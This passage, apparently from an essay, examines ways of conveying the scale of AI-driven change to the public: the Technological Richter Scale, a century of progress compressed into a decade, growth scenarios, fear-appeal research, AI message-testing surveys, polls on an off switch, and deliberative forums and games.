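The AI equivalent would be a yearly record of whether something still happens. A town could record whether its largest employer hired any trainees that year, or whether the best available AI could do a full day of a bookkeeper's work unaided. Because the question stays the same, people can't shift their baseline without noticing. But the choice of question matters. A record of whether computers could beat the world chess champion would have changed from no to yes in 1997, though daily life changed little.

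People also can't tell how large a change is from a single yes-or-no record. An internet-sized change and an industrial revolution might both end the hiring of trainee bookkeepers. To tell them apart, people would need to ask several questions, including one whose answer only the larger change would alter, such as whether most adults still work for a living.

### A Richter scale for inventions

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale from Nate Silver's *On the Edge* (2024), which puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. thezvi quotes Silver's fuller definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. At level 5, an invention matters within its own category, as Cool Ranch Doritos do among snacks. The video recorder is a high 6 and social media a high 7. Cars and the internet share level 8 with electricity, and level 9 includes fire, the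 printing press and nuclear weapons. An invention reaches 10 if it starts a new epoch for the planet, as AI would if it took control from humans.

Silver's scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it is based on. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about ten times as rare. Its main advantage is that people can compare a forecast with things they know. It can also show what two people disagree about. thezvi complains that many sceptics reject warnings about a level 10 technology when they actually expect AI to reach about level 8, and wants them to say so.

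The scale is limited as a way to tell an internet-sized change from a larger one. It puts electricity and the internet on the same level, although electricity won easily when thezvi asked Twitter users to choose between them. It also doesn't measure speed, so a level 9 technology that spreads over three centuries scores the same as one that spreads over ten years.

Someone who reads the levels as an ordinary score out of ten will also miss most of the disagreement between the experts and the public. The institute's experts expected AI to reach 8.06 on average and the public expected 7.25, which would be a difference of about 11% on an ordinary score. Taken literally, the gap of 0.81 levels means an effect 10⁰·⁸¹, or more than six times, as large. That figure is rough, because the institute averaged levels and nobody can measure the "power" of a credit card.

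The institute's survey shows that members of the public can answer on the scale. It didn't compare them with people who had answered in plain words, so it doesn't show whether the scale improved anyone's understanding. thezvi's polls were informal and reached only Twitter users who saw them. No published experiment appears to have tested the scale as a way of explaining AI.

### A century in ten years

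In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the speed of change by asking readers to imagine all the discoveries and inventions of the past hundred years arriving within ten. People would still need as long as they do now to deliberate, pass laws and bring up children, so change would come faster than they could respond to it.

Dividing familiar durations by ten helps convey what a tenfold speedup would be like. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted thirteen days, would have been over in 31 hours. A student who began a four-year degree in the world of 1985, with lecturers who used typewriters, would graduate in the world of 2025, with chatbots.

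In economic terms, an economy growing 2% a year becomes 7.2 times larger in a century. To do that in a decade, it would have to grow about 22% a year, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. This is only a rough translation, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about technological progress rather than output.

The thought experiment suits people's habit of imagining the future from familiar parts, since the past century is familiar and was full of change. But readers may picture antibiotics and jet aircraft arriving in quick succession, when the actual inventions would be ones they have never heard of. They may also find the pace so absurd that they dismiss the forecast, as some filmgoers did after watching New York freeze. Again, no one appears to have tested it on the public.

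### Three sizes of one sentence

"AI will transform the economy" could describe almost any of these futures. A speaker who wants listeners to tell them apart has to say how much faster the economy would grow and for how long. If growth rises from 2% to *g* for *n* years, the economy ends up

((1 + *g*) / 1.02)ⁿ

times as large as it would otherwise have been. The sentence can then become three claims.

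| Size of the change | What AI does to the economy | What it means for a household |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Growth is 3% a year for ten years, which leaves the economy about 10% larger than it would have been | You keep your occupation but do much of the work with new tools |
| Electricity | Growth is 3% a year for forty years, which leaves it almost 50% larger | You can probably retire from your present trade, but your children shouldn't count on a whole career in it |
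| The industrial revolution within a decade | Growth is 30% a year for ten years, which leaves it about eleven times as large | Before a child now aged eight turns nineteen, your family may be unable to live on wages |

The figures are illustrative and meant to be about the right size. American productivity grew roughly a percentage point a year faster in the decade after 1995, when computers and the internet spread, than in the two decades before. Electricity took about forty years to spread through American factories and homes. In the last row, the economy grows 13.8-fold in ten years, about as much as world output per person has grown since 1820.

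The first two claims predict the same growth for the first ten years but differ in how long the faster growth lasts, so a listener who hears only the rate can't tell them apart. A speaker should also give each claim its own probability, because someone can accept the first, doubt the second and reject the third.

The household column is easier to dispute than the arithmetic, because economists who accept that 30% growth is possible still disagree about whether wages would collapse or soar. But a concrete claim gives the listener something to question, which the original sentence didn't. Showing all three together should also help, as joint evaluation did in the survey experiments. This wording is untested.

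### Fear and something to do

A family that understands the third claim may still not know what to do about it. Health campaigners have long faced a similar problem with smoking and disease. They often use fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and how badly it could hurt the listener.

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could reach them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. When they judge efficacy to be high, they deal with the danger. Otherwise they deal with their fear, by changing the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

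*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could act effectively against the threat (high "efficacy"). Such appeals produced the most defensive reactions when efficacy was low. A larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Messages that included a statement about efficacy did better, but the analysis found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

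Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only the very few experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and had measured behaviour. In these experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Researchers agree that efficacy helps, but they still disagree about whether frightening people without offering them a way out does a little good or none.

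Most of this research concerns health, where people can reduce their own risk by stopping smoking or getting vaccinated. AI forecasts rarely come with a comparable action. The truck driver in the Associated Press survey who said there was nothing he could do to control AI was describing low efficacy, and he was largely right. It would be false to tell him that one phone call to Congress will keep him safe. An honest message might suggest a more modest step, such as finding out which skills a local employer is short of or joining a union that bargains over automation.

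Even when a fear appeal works, it may not give people a better sense of how large the threat is. A smoker can quit out of fear without knowing whether smoking kills one smoker in ten or one in two.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Researchers have begun to test messages about AI itself. In the largest comparison of themes, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

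Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent of any theme. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

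This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how well any of them works. In its simplest form, the score is

(times chosen as most likely − times chosen as least likely) / times shown

Each question produces one choice of each kind, so the scores for all the messages add up to zero. Some theme has to come last, even if every message would prompt people to act. The survey also recorded what people said would move them, and the petition links in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues showed how much people's answers can differ from what they do.

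Scope insensitivity could explain why extinction ranked last, even though it is a larger danger than unemployment. But people may also have thought extinction unlikely, or doubted that a petition could prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI.

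The theme that came first also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the danger as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment responded in nearly the opposite way, perhaps because the survey asked directly about unions and taxes.

The researchers openly argue in their paper for mobilising the public. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. They hope that people who worry about jobs and children will demand safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, and that these rules will later help protect against catastrophes. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a common environmental cause. They admit that campaigns could stall after winning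 something minor, such as age limits on chatbots.

The plan could succeed without changing how much people expect AI to transform society. A mother who wants chatbots audited because one harmed a teenager has a good reason, and the audit might also catch a more dangerous system. She could still expect AI to leave the rest of society much as it is. That doesn't matter if campaigners only need her to support an audit law, but it would if they later asked her to accept large sacrifices, such as a long halt to development, to prevent a danger she has never pictured.

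The alternatives offered also affect how much support a policy gets. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. It also found that 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. The institute calls its research independent, but the report reads as an argument for mandatory standards. Its questions also varied the policy rather than the size of the change.

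The same poll found that 86% favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to picture and sounds effective, which may explain its popularity. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, and the institute notes that researchers consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem. A message built around an off switch could therefore give people more confidence than the technology justifies.

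### Forums and games

Unlike a short message, a deliberative forum gives people time to ask questions. It brings together a cross-section of the public, gives them briefing material and access to experts, and lets them discuss an issue for hours or days. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one about AI chatbots in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked for their opinions before and after. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like humans, provided users know they are talking to a chatbot.

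Meta sells chatbots and commissioned the forum, which is a reason for some caution about the choice of questions. The forum asked people how chatbots should behave, so it offers no evidence about whether discussion helps people judge the size of a change. A forum could measure this fairly easily by asking participants to estimate the probability of each of the three claims in the table before and after the discussion.

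Role-play has people spend an afternoon dealing with the consequences of a forecast. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies through several years of rapid progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games, based on facilitators' observations. It describes how players behaved, including a strong tendency to race one another. The review didn't test whether players understood AI forecasts better afterwards, and the players were not a sample of the general public.

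In the World Climate exercise, players negotiate as national delegations, and a computer model calculates how much warming their pledges would allow. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 2,000 players in eight countries. Afterwards, players knew more about climate change, felt it was more urgent and were keener to act. The players who became keener to act were those whose sense of urgency had grown, while gains in knowledge made no clear difference. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come simply from spending hours on the subject.

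Players of World Climate can learn something true about scale when their pledges fall short, because climate scientists broadly agree on how emissions affect temperature. An AI version would have no agreed model of how decisions about AI affect growth, jobs or danger. Its designer would have to choose how fast AI advances and what follows from it, so any stronger sense of scale that players gained would depend on the designer's forecast.
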